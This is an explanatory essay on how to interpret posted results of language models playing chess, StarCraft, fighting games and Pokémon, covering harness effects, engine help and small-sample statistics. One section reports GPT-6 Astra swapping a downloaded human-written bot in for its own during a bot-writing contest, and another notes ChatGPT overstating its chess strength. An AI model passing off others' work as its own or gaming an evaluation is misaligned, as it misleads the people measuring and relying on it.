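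According to HotHardware's *Checkmate*, ChatGPT first received the Atari's own graphics. It confused the pieces and wrote that the icons were too abstract, so Caruso switched to standard chess notation, but that did not help. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT got 'absolutely wrecked' at chess by the 48-year-old Atari VCS* quotes Caruso as saying that ChatGPT kept losing track of the pieces and sometimes tried to move ones the Atari had already captured. For 90 minutes, Caruso corrected its errors about the board several times per turn and stopped it from making awful moves, until ChatGPT conceded.

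It is unclear how many games they played. Tom's Hardware mentions "initial losses" before the change of icons, while PC Gamer describes what sounds like one long game. It is safest to treat the result as one session with one model.

The session is good evidence that GPT-4o could fail badly at following a chess game in ordinary conversation. Caruso tried two formats and gave it a lot of help, but it still failed. The session also shows that ChatGPT's claims about its own strength were unreliable, since it had suggested the match and predicted an easy win. However, all the corrections became part of the conversation, so by the end ChatGPT's input was a long text full of wrong positions, which may have made its task harder.

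The session is much weaker evidence about the best models of the time. The headline in Tom's Hardware called GPT-4o "OpenAI's newest model", but ChatGPT users could already choose o3. Two months earlier, in *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, o3 had completed a game without losing track of the position.

Critics objected that chess is the wrong test for a language model. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM whom Hong interviewed, called chess "a search problem" and said that language models are built to predict the next word. This is a fair answer to anyone who took the result as proof that AI is useless, but it doesn't fully explain the loss, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct also predicts the next word and had beaten Stockfish level 4 two years earlier. Hay added that ChatGPT would probably win if it could write code and keep notes. He may be right, but the code might then be computing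 many of the moves.

*Playing chess with GPT*, a web page with a small chess program built in response to the Atari story, makes a more specific objection. It argues that nobody should expect a language model to keep the board "in its head" over many turns, but that an advanced model given the current position each turn should suggest legal and moderately competent moves.

The evidence that the setup was to blame is mixed. PhoneArena's *You won't believe what the Atari 2600 from 1977 did to ChatGPT* reports that when Caruso set Microsoft's Copilot against the Atari, Copilot lost despite getting a screenshot of the board after every Atari move. Copilot may have misread the screenshots, but LLM Chess, by Kolasani and colleagues, avoids that problem by providing the board as text, along with the legal moves. In 30 games there against the random player, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o won once,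 lost twice and drew 27 times, and neither loss came from breaking the protocol. GPT-4o thus made legal moves when given the current position, but still played poorly.

GPT-4o played much better chess when Dynomight gave it the full move list and a few examples. LLM Chess, by contrast, shows the model the current board but no earlier moves. This suggests that GPT-4o's skill depended heavily on seeing the game as a list of moves. It might well have beaten the Atari with Dynomight's prompt, though only a rematch could show whether it would.

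Caruso defended the test by asking whether losing the board is "really any different from forgetting other crucial context in a conversation". The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* took a similar view, arguing that ChatGPT lost because it could not remember, rather than from a lack of knowledge. The defence has some force, because Caruso used ChatGPT the way most people do, and few of them would have known to paste in three example games. But only tests with contracts could show whether trouble with a chessboard predicts trouble with, say, a long contract.

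### Chess ability in late 2025 and 2026

A reasoning model's results can depend on how much reasoning it is set to do. LLM Chess tests this by changing a model's reasoning setting while keeping everything else the same. Moving o4-mini from the low to the medium setting cut its blunders from 11.2% to 4.2% of moves and raised how often it found the engine's best move from 10.8% to 19.5%. A posted failure that doesn't mention the reasoning setting therefore omits a factor that can more than halve the blunder rate.

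Extra thinking did not always help older models. In notes on an early version of the project, Saplin wrote that models seemed to do even worse when the prompt told them to evaluate their options before moving, so the effect of such a prompt needs to be tested.

The best models of late 2025 could beat an average chess.com player, but their chess skill was still uneven. On Epoch AI's chess puzzles, which give the position in FEN, the best score in December 2025 was below 40%.

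*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 13 models in more than 800 games. No model beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs rated about 1100, and some lost to random play. The paper also reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, improved substantially after extra training on chess and came close to much larger reasoning models. That training changed the model itself, so the improvement doesn't show what the original Qwen3-8B could do with a better prompt.

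The newest ratings come from ChessBench, a benchmark by the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield. The AI model Claude wrote a summary of the results, *ChessBench* (2026), in July 2026, and the blogger jonathan (2026) posted it under the title *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119. Companies have released newer models since.

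ChessBench also gives each model a *coherence* score, which is the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.915. Neither share can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4 must have played at least 91.5% of its games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so it must have done the same in at least 81% of its games.

According to the summary, models have low ratings because they lose track of the board, but judging by its own numbers, illegal moves seem to be only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 was the most coherent model but ranked fourth in rating, while the less coherent Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first. If Gemini forfeits 19% of its games through illegal moves and still scores 50% against an equal opponent, it must score about 62% in the remaining games, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 80 Elo points. Without forfeits,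 its rating would rise from 1149 to about 1230, still far below a master's.

The summary's main evidence is an experiment with Claude Opus. When the model received a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%. This huge effect of the setup shows that working out the legal moves was a major obstacle. But 27% of the moves were still illegal with the list, and those failures need another explanation, such as trouble with the required format. The experiment also does not show that the model had lost track of the position, a caveat that appears in one passage of the summary. A model could know where all the pieces are and still overlook that one of them is pinned, meaning that it cannot move without exposing its king.

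### Why the ratings differ

Reported chess ratings for language models include 758, 1149 and 1750. These are for different models, but even the same model would get different ratings from different tests. The table compares four of the test setups.

| Test | What the model sees | After an illegal move | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong user, 2023 (special prompt) | All moves so far | The user asks again; if that fails, the game ends | The user, then Stockfish levels 1 to 3 |
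| Acher, 2023 | All moves so far, as one text or as separate messages | The game ends and counts as a loss in the stricter rating | Stockfish at several levels, or random moves |
| Dynomight, 2024 (OpenAI models) | All moves so far | Up to ten tries, then the program plays a random legal move | Stockfish at its easiest level |
| Kolasani and colleagues, 2025 | The current board and legal moves on request, but no earlier moves | Up to three tries, then a loss | Random moves, then the engine Dragon 1 |

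Allowing retries can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of choosing an illegal move on each attempt. With one attempt per turn, it has a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves (0.95 to the power of 40). With three independent attempts, it fails a turn only if all three are illegal, which happens about once in 8,000 turns, and its chance of getting through 40 moves is above 99%. In practice the attempts are not fully independent. The LessWrong user asked again after both illegal moves in the table above, and the retries did not help.

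Dynomight's rule has a different side effect. A model that cannot find a legal move stays in the game, but the random move played for it may ruin its position. The failure then looks like bad chess, whereas in Acher's test it would have been a forfeit.

Posts also confuse the share of moves that are illegal with the share of games that contain an illegal move. In Acher's test, only 0.3% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves against Stockfish were illegal, but 16% of its games contained at least one. The two rates differ because each game gave the model about 50 chances to make an illegal move.

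Board format can favour one model over another. A completion model trained on game records may do best with a list of moves, and could struggle in LLM Chess, which never provides one. A newer reasoning model may do better with a clear statement of the current position. The software that reads the answers can also determine which models pass. Saplin at first accepted only replies that matched the required wording exactly, which worked for OpenAI's models but caused trouble when other models were added. Saplin then rewrote the program to find the move inside a longer reply.

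A model's rating depends on the ratings assigned to its opponents. Acher's ratings rest on estimates for Stockfish's skill levels, so a gap of a few hundred points between Acher's ratings and those in LLM Chess may mean very little. Results also depend on how a test treats technical failures. LLM Chess counts games in which a model timed out against Dragon, because a real user would also be left waiting, but it doesn't count timeouts against the random player.

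Comparisons *within* one of these tests are much safer, because the scale hardly matters if a model gains 200 points when only the reasoning setting changes.

### How to check a posted failure

Before running any tests, it helps to replay the game and see how the model failed. A legal but terrible move, an illegal move, and a correct move in the wrong notation have different likely causes. If the post includes the harness, it also helps to check how it handles spaces, promotions and replies.

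Then a tester can go through these steps with the same model, starting a fresh conversation each time:

1. **Repeat the original setup.** Use the poster's prompt and settings unchanged, at least ten times if possible. If the model succeeds in most of these runs, the post probably showed an unlucky one. If it keeps failing, the number of failures is the baseline for everything that follows.
2. **Change the format.** Replace a screenshot with text, or single moves with the complete list of moves. For a model that seems to know the game but answers in the wrong form, add two or three worked examples.
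3. **Supply the current state.** Give the correct position at every turn, in FEN or as a simple diagram, and keep it correct. Asking the model to maintain the position itself is a different test. A list of legal moves goes further still, so it should be a separate condition.
4. **Raise the reasoning setting.** Keep the original prompt, and select a higher setting by hand instead of relying on the product to choose one.

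Each step should start from the original setup and change one thing. Otherwise the tester ends up like the LessWrong user, with a clear improvement and two possible causes. If no single change helps, it is worth trying all of them together, since two obstacles may each be enough to cause the failure. If that works, the tester can remove the changes one by one to see which the model needs.

Playing full games is slow, so a tester can instead take the position just before the first illegal move and ask the model for the next move 20 times in each format. Suppose the model gives 3 legal moves out of 20 in the original conversation, 4 with the full move list, 18 with the current position and 5 with more reasoning. These invented results would suggest that the model had trouble working out the position. If it instead gave about 4 legal moves out of 20 in every format, the setup would be a less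 likely explanation for the failure. Repeating the test with a few positions from other games would reduce the risk of relying on an unusual one.

A test of single positions cannot show whether the model would go on to win. The tester needs complete games against the same opponent to find that out, as GPT-4o's 27 draws against random moves show.

Sometimes the company has already withdrawn the model tested in the post. Running the steps on its successor shows whether the failure still occurs, which is often what a reader wants to know, but it cannot show what caused the original failure.

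## When a model succeeds: finding out what did the playing

A win can mislead people as easily as a loss, since a generous harness, a chess engine or a helpful user can make a weak model look strong. People can also easily credit the user for the model's play. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow describes building a version of StarCraft, a real-time strategy game, that people could play only by giving orders to an AI agent. Some friends who had hardly ever played StarCraft did surprisingly well. When Swerdlow asked why, they said they hadn't done much and had asked their agent to attack.

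At least six things can contribute to a win. The table gives the signs of each and a way to test for it, usually by removing it and playing again.

| What may have helped | How it shows | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Results change when a different model plays in the same setup | Put a much weaker model, or random moves, in its place |
| The harness | The model receives maps, lists of legal moves, saved notes or extra tries | Take these away one at a time |
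| Tools | The log contains web searches or programs that the model ran | Switch them off and play again |
| A specialised engine | The system contains a game-playing program, or its moves match an engine's unusually often | Replace the engine with a plain description of the position |
| Human hints | The user corrects errors, gives advice or questions only the bad moves | Let a script pass on the opponent's moves and nothing else |
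| Copied work | Moves, text or code match something already published | Delete the copy and block downloads; if the model may have memorised a solution, change the problem slightly |

The first test, and the one people most often forget, is to play random moves with the same help against the same opponent. If random moves also win, the model probably contributed little. If strong models win and weak ones lose, the model matters, though it may still need the help.

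Users can give hints without noticing. Suppose a model has to choose between two chess moves and picks the better one 60% of the time. If the user asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong choice, and the model always switches in response, it ends up with the better move every time, although its judgement has not improved. If the user asked the same question after every choice and the model always switched, it would be right only 40% of the time.

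As with a failure, the tester should change one thing at a time, but some parts must be replaced, not just removed. A model that loses its only view of the board can't play at all, so its failure would prove nothing. A fair test gives it the same information in another form.

### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

In October 2026, three Princeton researchers released Queen, a system that picks a chess move and explains it in English. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate its rating at 2697, which they describe as the level of a typical grandmaster. They put GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, although both models are much larger than Queen.

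Queen has three main parts. A network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero reads the position. By itself, this network plays at a nearly superhuman level without calculating ahead. SmolLM3-3B, a small language model with little or no training in chess, writes the answer. A bridge between the two lets the language model use the network's internal representation of the board for every word it writes.

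The researchers first trained the bridge on questions whose answers a program could verify, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained the system on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782. Seven more rounds raised it to 2697. In each round, the system analysed the positions its candidate moves led to, another language model merged these analyses into an explanation of the original position, and the system trained on that explanation. Stockfish screened out bad lines and supplied a good move when all the candidates were poor.

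To get the ratings, each system played 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines rated from 1978 to 2865 on the Lichess scale. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on that scale in blitz, a fast form of chess. Queen played no people in these games, so the comparison with grandmasters depends on the scale. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) objects that the researchers calibrated the scale using the known strength of Leela networks, which are related to the one inside Queen. This could distort the exact figure, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of almost 500 points over Gemini, which faced the same eight engines.

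To find out what the chess network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a text list of every piece's position. In a second test, they kept the network but skipped the training that teaches the language model to read it. They ran both tests on the early version because the later rounds are expensive. The table shows the estimated ratings, including Novaknown's figure for the network alone, and how often each system's first move in 1,000 tactical puzzles avoided a serious mistake.

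| System | Estimated rating | First moves without a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Leela network alone | 2987 | – |
| Finished Queen | 2697 | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% |
| Early Queen | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Early Queen, text list instead of the network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Early Queen, network kept but reading lessons skipped | 514 | 1.3% |

The rating of 514 looks like the lowest figure the method could produce. Novaknown reports that Queen's language model lost all 32 games without the network, and C1-4B, an older chess model of similar size, has exactly the same rating after losing all 32 of its games. A player who scores no points has no definite Elo rating, because any low enough number fits the results. By the Elo formula, even a player rated 1000 would expect only about 0.03 points from those 32 games and would almost certainly lose them all.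 The puzzles are better evidence here, and they show the same collapse.

Novaknown calculates that removing the engine lowers Queen's score by 2,183 points, but that figure compares the finished version with the network to the early version without it. A like-for-like comparison would start from the early version's score with the network, 1782. Nobody knows how well the text-only version would have played after seven more rounds. The test also doesn't show that language models in general need an engine to play chess, since gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached about 1750 on Mathieu Acher's scale without one.

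Novaknown also sums up the system as "The grandmaster is Leela," which is half right. Without the network, the early version could hardly play. But the version that kept the network and skipped the reading lessons did even worse on the puzzles, so the network alone was not enough. Because removing either part destroys nearly all of the skill, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the credit. Training also added 915 points between the early and finished versions, apparently without any change to the network.

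Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether Queen simply copies the network's preferred move and invents a reason afterwards. They took 1,000 positions in which at least five moves were almost equally good. Queen chose the network's favourite in 46.2% of them, another of its top five in 39.1%, and something else in the rest. This rules out exact copying, but it doesn't show that Queen could choose well without the network, because the language model can use the network's representation of the board and still choose a different move. Looking for engine matches can also miss an engine inside a system, because the system may disagree with that engine more than half the time, at least when several moves are good.

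The researchers also replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with templates filled in from engine analysis. After three of the later rounds, this variant was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for Queen at the same stage, so Queen's strength does not depend on having learned from Sol. Both versions still learned from Stockfish, however, and a test that removes help during play cannot measure what a system learned from help during training.

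Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, and gave its own explanations 3.61. Sol is a poor judge of a comparison that includes its own work, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that this is a weakness in Queen and suspect that false ideas get passed from one training round to the next. A good move from Queen is therefore weak evidence that the explanation given with it is sound.

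The paper supports the claim that Queen, as a complete system, plays much stronger chess than GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the paper's tests, but not that a small language model has learned to outplay them unaided. Bhaskar and colleagues are open about the network, but a post that quotes only the ratings would give the impression that the language model did it alone.

### The StarCraft bot that GPT-6 Astra downloaded

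In the StarSkirmish contest, each language model gets an hour to write a bot, a program that plays StarCraft by itself. The bots then play each other. On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's bot faced one by Claude Opus 5.5 and a human-written bot called Pluto. Kicevski (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, reports that Astra was struggling and downloaded Stardust, which the organiser, Kai McPheeters, described as the top-rated human-written bot. Bruce Nielsen created Stardust in 2020.

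The organisers noticed the swap, according to Life.ru's *ИИ поймали на читерстве на турнире по StarCraft* (2026), which cites the gaming site Kotaku. McPheeters restored Astra's own code to keep Stardust from contaminating the run, then let the run continue. Reports differ on how far the swap got. Kicevski writes that Astra "tried" to use Stardust, while IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) says Astra ran it in place of its own bot.

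Restoring the code was in effect a removal test, and Astra's own bot did poorly. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes two posts that McPheeters wrote that Sunday. McPheeters first asked, "Can GPT-6 Astra avoid going 0 — 1000?" and two hours later answered no. The quoted posts don't name the opponents, so this is only a rough sign of how weak the bot was. The controlled test in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) provides clearer evidence. With web access switched off, Astra wrote the best bots of any model, but they won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots.

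IBTimes UK describes a debate about whether Astra cheated or found a resourceful solution. The answer depends on the instructions. Kicevski points out that the task was to build a bot, not to import a finished one. If somebody had asked for the strongest StarCraft bot available within an hour, downloading Stardust would have been sensible. Either way, any wins would have been evidence of Nielsen's skill at writing bots, not Astra's.

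Here the model itself copied the work, rather than using a harness or engine that a person supplied. Someone who posts such a result may not know about the copying. For any task where a model has internet access, a reader should therefore ask for its download log as well as the prompt.

### A 6–0 win in Mortal Kombat II

According to a repost of a December 2026 video, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra six games to none in the fighting game *Mortal Kombat II*. The models had written programs beforehand to control their fighters. Both models used low reasoning settings. One had also built the program that refereed the match, and the other had checked it. The match restarted after a dispute about the rules.

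The fighter programs fought the match, so the result is evidence about which model wrote the better program, and hardly any evidence about how well either model would react to a punch on the screen. In some tests, this distinction is clear from the start. LLM Skirmish, in which models write code that plays a strategy game, was designed to test coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 85 wins and 15 losses in its standings.

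StarCraft shows how different the two skills can be. The models in Swerdlow's benchmark played directly, giving orders while the game ran, and none got beyond a beginner's level. GPT-6 Astra beat the other models there too, but someone who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge what it could do in the other format.

A six-game sweep may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems, even if luck can't explain it. If the programs stayed the same throughout, the match compared one program by Claude with one program by GPT. Either model might write a much better or worse one on its next attempt. To compare the models, a tester would have to ask each for several programs, from a fresh start each time, and play them all against each other.

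A small error in the referee could also favour one side in every game, for example by passing one fighter's commands to the game slightly sooner. The other contestant's check lowers this risk, but a model can miss a mistake in code. A simple test is to swap the two sides and replay the match with the same programs. A referee that neither contestant wrote would be better still.

The restart matters mainly if something changed between the two attempts. If a model could revise its program after seeing part of the first attempt, it had practice that the final score doesn't reflect. The abandoned games and both versions of the programs would show whether this happened.

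The low reasoning settings limit the claim further. In Swerdlow's live StarCraft games, GPT-6 Astra won all 18 at its highest listed setting and 14 of 18 at low. More thinking does not always help in a live game, because the opponent keeps moving while the model thinks. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of 18 at medium and only 11 at the highest setting. A model that writes its program before the match loses no game time by thinking longer, so higher settings would probably improve both fighters, and their ranking might change.

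A repost may also leave things out. Anyone who wants to rely on this match should look for the full original video, the two fighter programs and the referee's code. With the code, other people could rerun the fights.

### Pokémon and other long games

Claude, Gemini and GPT models have all played Pokémon in public. NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* describes live Twitch broadcasts in which Claude played the Red version and Gemini the Blue. Viewers compared the two models' progress, even though their harnesses gave them different maps, memory and helpers.

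These differences affect what the model has to do. Julian Togelius, a professor at NYU, says the first challenge for a language model is to understand what it sees: "What do these pixels mean?" A harness that turns the screen into a text map, with the walls and doors marked, interprets much of the screen for the model. If the map also records where the player has already been, the model doesn't have to remember it.

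Memory matters because a playthrough is too long to fit in a model's context window. A harness may let the model write notes, summarise old events automatically, or store facts for it. A model that walks in circles for hours may have poor judgement, or its harness may have lost a note that a cave was a dead end.

Helpers can take over whole parts of the game. A route-finding program can work out the path once the model has named a destination. A second copy of the model, with a fresh prompt, can work on a puzzle or criticise the plan. When a second copy helps, all the thinking still comes from the same model, but the person who built the harness decided when the model should stop and think again, and that decision may account for much of the skill.

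The finishing time of a run therefore cannot show which model is better at Pokémon. A fair comparison would run each model in each harness. Suppose model A earns eight badges with a rich harness and model B earns three with a plain one. If they swap harnesses and B earns eight while A earns three, the harness explains the gap. If A still earns about eight and B about three, the model explains it. A mixed result is more likely, and with only one run of each combination, the results would depend a good deal on luck.

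The same problem arises when a new Claude or GPT model gets further than the old one, because the builder may have improved the harness in the meantime. Rerunning the old model in the new harness would show how much of the gain came from the harness.

By 2026, people had moved on to harder games. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast, CozyBlaze, had Astra play through all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The run took 3,336 tool calls (requests to the surrounding software) and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's normal developer prices.

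Finishing Portal is a far bigger achievement than anything in the chess posts of 2023. How much credit the model deserves depends on what those 3,336 calls did. Over 24 hours, they averaged about one every 26 seconds, which is slow for a game with timed jumps. The harness may have paused the game between calls, or a single call may have made several movements. Astra worked out nearly everything if each call pressed a button or fetched a picture, but less if some calls read exact positions from the game's memory or ran a ready-made routine for a difficult jump.

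Astra played World of Warcraft without a screen, reading server data that a human player doesn't see, so its 40-minute time is not comparable with a person's. The run also didn't test whether Astra could find its way by looking. A second run with only the screen would test that.

### "A model with its tools is what people use"

A good reply to much of this is that few people use a bare language model. They use a product that can search the web, run code and save notes, and they care whether the whole product works. We don't discount an accountant's work for using a calculator, and the same reasoning applies to a model that uses tools.

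The reply is right about claims that name the whole system. Swerdlow's leaderboard lists entries such as "Codex Astra / xhigh", which gives OpenAI's Codex harness, the model and the reasoning setting. Readers can correctly conclude that this combination won all 18 of its games. Similarly, a chess player who wants strong moves with some explanation has good reason to choose Queen over GPT-5.6 Sol, and need not care which part found the move.

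A post about a model that used a special harness is good evidence for readers who are willing to set that harness up, but much weaker evidence about the product that everyone else has. Someone who opens an ordinary chat window does not get a Leela network or a program that reads World of Warcraft's files.

The reply is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Queen beats GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison where only Queen has a chess network. If Sol could consult the same network and play its top-ranked move, it should play at about the network's level of 2987. The Elo formula predicts that a player of that strength would score about 84% against Queen. The order would flip even though neither language model had changed. To rank the models themselves, a tester has to give them the same tools. A tester who instead lets each model use the best tools available should describe the result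 as a comparison of systems.

If a model succeeded by relying on a specialized tool, the result gives little support to claims about what the model could do elsewhere. Leela's network can only play chess, and a Pokémon map is no use in Portal. If the model relied on a general tool, such as the ability to write and run code, the success is more likely to carry over, because the model can use that tool in other tasks too.

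The reply also does not excuse a broken rule. Web access was one of Astra's tools in StarSkirmish, but the contest was about what the models could build in an hour, and Astra had not built Stardust.

People who reply that the complete product deserves the credit when it wins should also blame it when it loses. By that standard, GPT-4o's defeat by the Atari program was a real failure of ChatGPT as Robert Caruso used it. A fan who credits the model for every win and blames the setup for every loss is no longer testing the model, because no result could count against it.

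## How much a few games can show

If a model beats an opponent 7–3 without help choosing its moves, luck may still explain much of the result. When two equally strong players play ten games without draws, one of them will win by 7–3 or more about 34% of the time.

### Confidence intervals

A *confidence interval* is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results. In a match, the true rate is the share of games the model would win in a very long series under the same conditions. If a model wins 7 of 10 games, the exact 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%.

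If a model wins seven games out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 35% to 93%. The result would be surprising if the true rate were outside those limits. If the true rate were 35%, the model would win seven or more games only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 93%, the model would win seven or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many experiments, where at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

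Turning the Elo formula around converts a win rate p into a rating lead:

Elo lead = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

| Result, no draws | True win rate | Elo lead over the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 2.5% to 100% | −636 or higher |
| 4–0 | 40% to 100% | −72 or higher |
| 6–0 | 54% to 100% | +28 or higher |
| 7–3 | 35% to 93% | −109 to +457 |
| 70–30 | 60% to 79% | +70 to +228 |

A player who wins 7–3 could be clearly weaker than the opponent or more than 400 rating points stronger. A 70–30 result shows that the winner is stronger, but the lead could still be modest or large. Playing ten times as many games makes the range of plausible rating differences only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of games.

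A 6–0 sweep, like the one in the Mortal Kombat match, is fairly good evidence that the players differ in skill. If they were equal, one side or the other would sweep an average of one in 32 six-game matches. But the winner's true win rate could be as low as 54%, so the sweep doesn't show that the winner is much better.

These calculations count every game as a win or a loss. Scores vary less when there are many draws, so the interval is then usually wider than it needs to be.

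Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of games. For a 6–0 sweep it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate and which puts the lower limit for a 6–0 sweep at 61%. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice, but the extra width does little harm when the worry is that a result was luck.

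A few games can still refute a strong claim. If someone says a model gets through 95% of its chess games without an illegal move, and it makes an illegal move in each of the first three games, that is strong evidence against the claim. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of three failures in a row is 1 in 8,000.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

People often post that a model has played several games without a mistake. The *rule of three* is a quick way to judge such a record. If a model has no failures in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n.

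The rule comes from asking what failure rate would make a clean record surprising. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

The approximation is useless for very small numbers of games. In Karthik Tadepalli's test, o3 played one whole game without losing track of the position. The exact upper limit on the failure rate after one clean game is 95%, so that game alone provides almost no evidence about how often o3 would fail.

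The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the intervals in the earlier table put 2.5% at each end. For large n, 3.7/n matches that table.

Nicholas Carlini's chess bot had made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. If we take this as 3,000 moves, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,000 moves. At that limit, about 4% of 40-move games would still contain an illegal move. Even this is a little optimistic, because moves within a game are not fully independent.

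Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so they don't show that a model is unable to do the task.

### How many games it takes to find a real gap

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. "Detecting" usually means getting a result so lopsided that equal players would produce one like it less than 5% of the time.

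For a head-to-head match without draws, the required number of games is approximately:

n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

Here p is the stronger player's true win rate, which the Elo formula gives for any rating gap.

| Real gap | Stronger player's win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 Elo | 76% | about 27 |
| 100 Elo | 64% | about 100 |
| 50 Elo | 57% | about 380 |

Halving the skill gap between two players roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Most posted matches are far too short to detect even a 200-point gap reliably. In ten games, only a score of 9–1 or 10–0 would be strong enough evidence of a gap, and a player 200 points stronger scores that well about 27% of the time. A close score in a short match is therefore poor evidence that two models are equally good.

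Comparing two models by having each play an engine takes more games than having them play each other. Suppose one model is 50 points stronger than the engine and the other is 50 points weaker. Each would need about 190 games, for a total of about 380, nearly four times as many as a direct match. The extra games can still be worthwhile because they also measure both models against a known rating.

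### What breaks the arithmetic

The calculations so far assume that the tester decided the number of games in advance and that no game influenced another. Posted matches often break one of these conditions.

Stopping a match when one player is ahead makes a lead more likely to arise by chance. If two equal players play 20 games, each has a 25% chance of finishing at least three wins ahead. If one player's fan can end the match as soon as that player leads by three, that player's chance rises to 50%. Readers can't tell from the final score that this happened. Stopping because the money has run out is fine as long as the score doesn't affect the decision. Retrying a task until it succeeds is a more extreme version of the same problem.

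A chess engine with fixed settings may always give the same reply in a given position, and a language model at a low temperature often will too, so ten games from the usual starting position can include several copies of the same game. To reduce this repetition, a tester can use a varied set of openings and play each one twice with colours swapped. If the results still depend heavily on the opening, 20 games from ten openings provide less information than 20 independent games.

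Questions in a benchmark can also be related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Miller (2024) of Anthropic, examines DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. The test was therefore about as informative as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

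If each model writes one program that then plays every game, as may have happened in the Mortal Kombat match, the tester has to count programs written instead of games played. Even a thousand fights would then give a sample size of one per model.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found that results can differ widely between runs with the same settings. They asked AI coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. They tested three agents with two models each, and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. They then used a million flights the agents had never seen to score every finished program on the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one.

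Identical runs of a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When the researchers compared two agents using three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the differences they saw would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent. The million test flights could not reduce this variation between runs, because they only measured each finished program more precisely. The exact numbers apply to this one task, but the problem will arise wherever a model writes something once and the tester scores it many times.

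A 7–3 win over an engine rated 1500 puts the model's rating between 1391 and 1957. If the engine's real rating could be anywhere from 1300 to 1700, that range widens to 1191 to 2157. More games would give a more precise estimate of the rating difference between the model and the engine, but not of the engine's own rating. Estimates for Stockfish's levels have varied so much between posts that uncertainty about the engine's rating can matter more than the number of games.

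**All wins or all losses.** A player who has lost every game, like the version of Queen without its chess network, has no finite Elo rating, and neither does one who has won every game. A rating system can still produce a number by starting with an assumption about the player's rating and adjusting it based on the games.

chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* shows how much that assumption can matter. This public list covers well over a hundred models and settings, and gives a 95% interval for most of the ratings. Among the entries that have lost all their games, four have exactly the same rating, −48, and the same interval, −642 to 545. Yet two of these have played one game, one has played three and one has played five. For these four, the additional losses evidently told the system nothing.

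Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting is near the top of the chessbenchllm ratings, at 2101, even though it lost its only game. According to chessbenchllm's notes, new players start at 1500. A loss cannot raise a rating by 600 points, so the number must come largely from some other assumption. Perhaps it is based partly on the same model's results at other settings. The rating's interval, 1627 to 2574, is a much better guide to the model's skill than the rating itself.

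### Luck in dice and cards

On 15 July 1979, BKG 9.8, a computer program written by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, beat the new world backgammon champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in a match for a $5,000 prize in Monte Carlo. It was the first program to beat a world champion at a board game.

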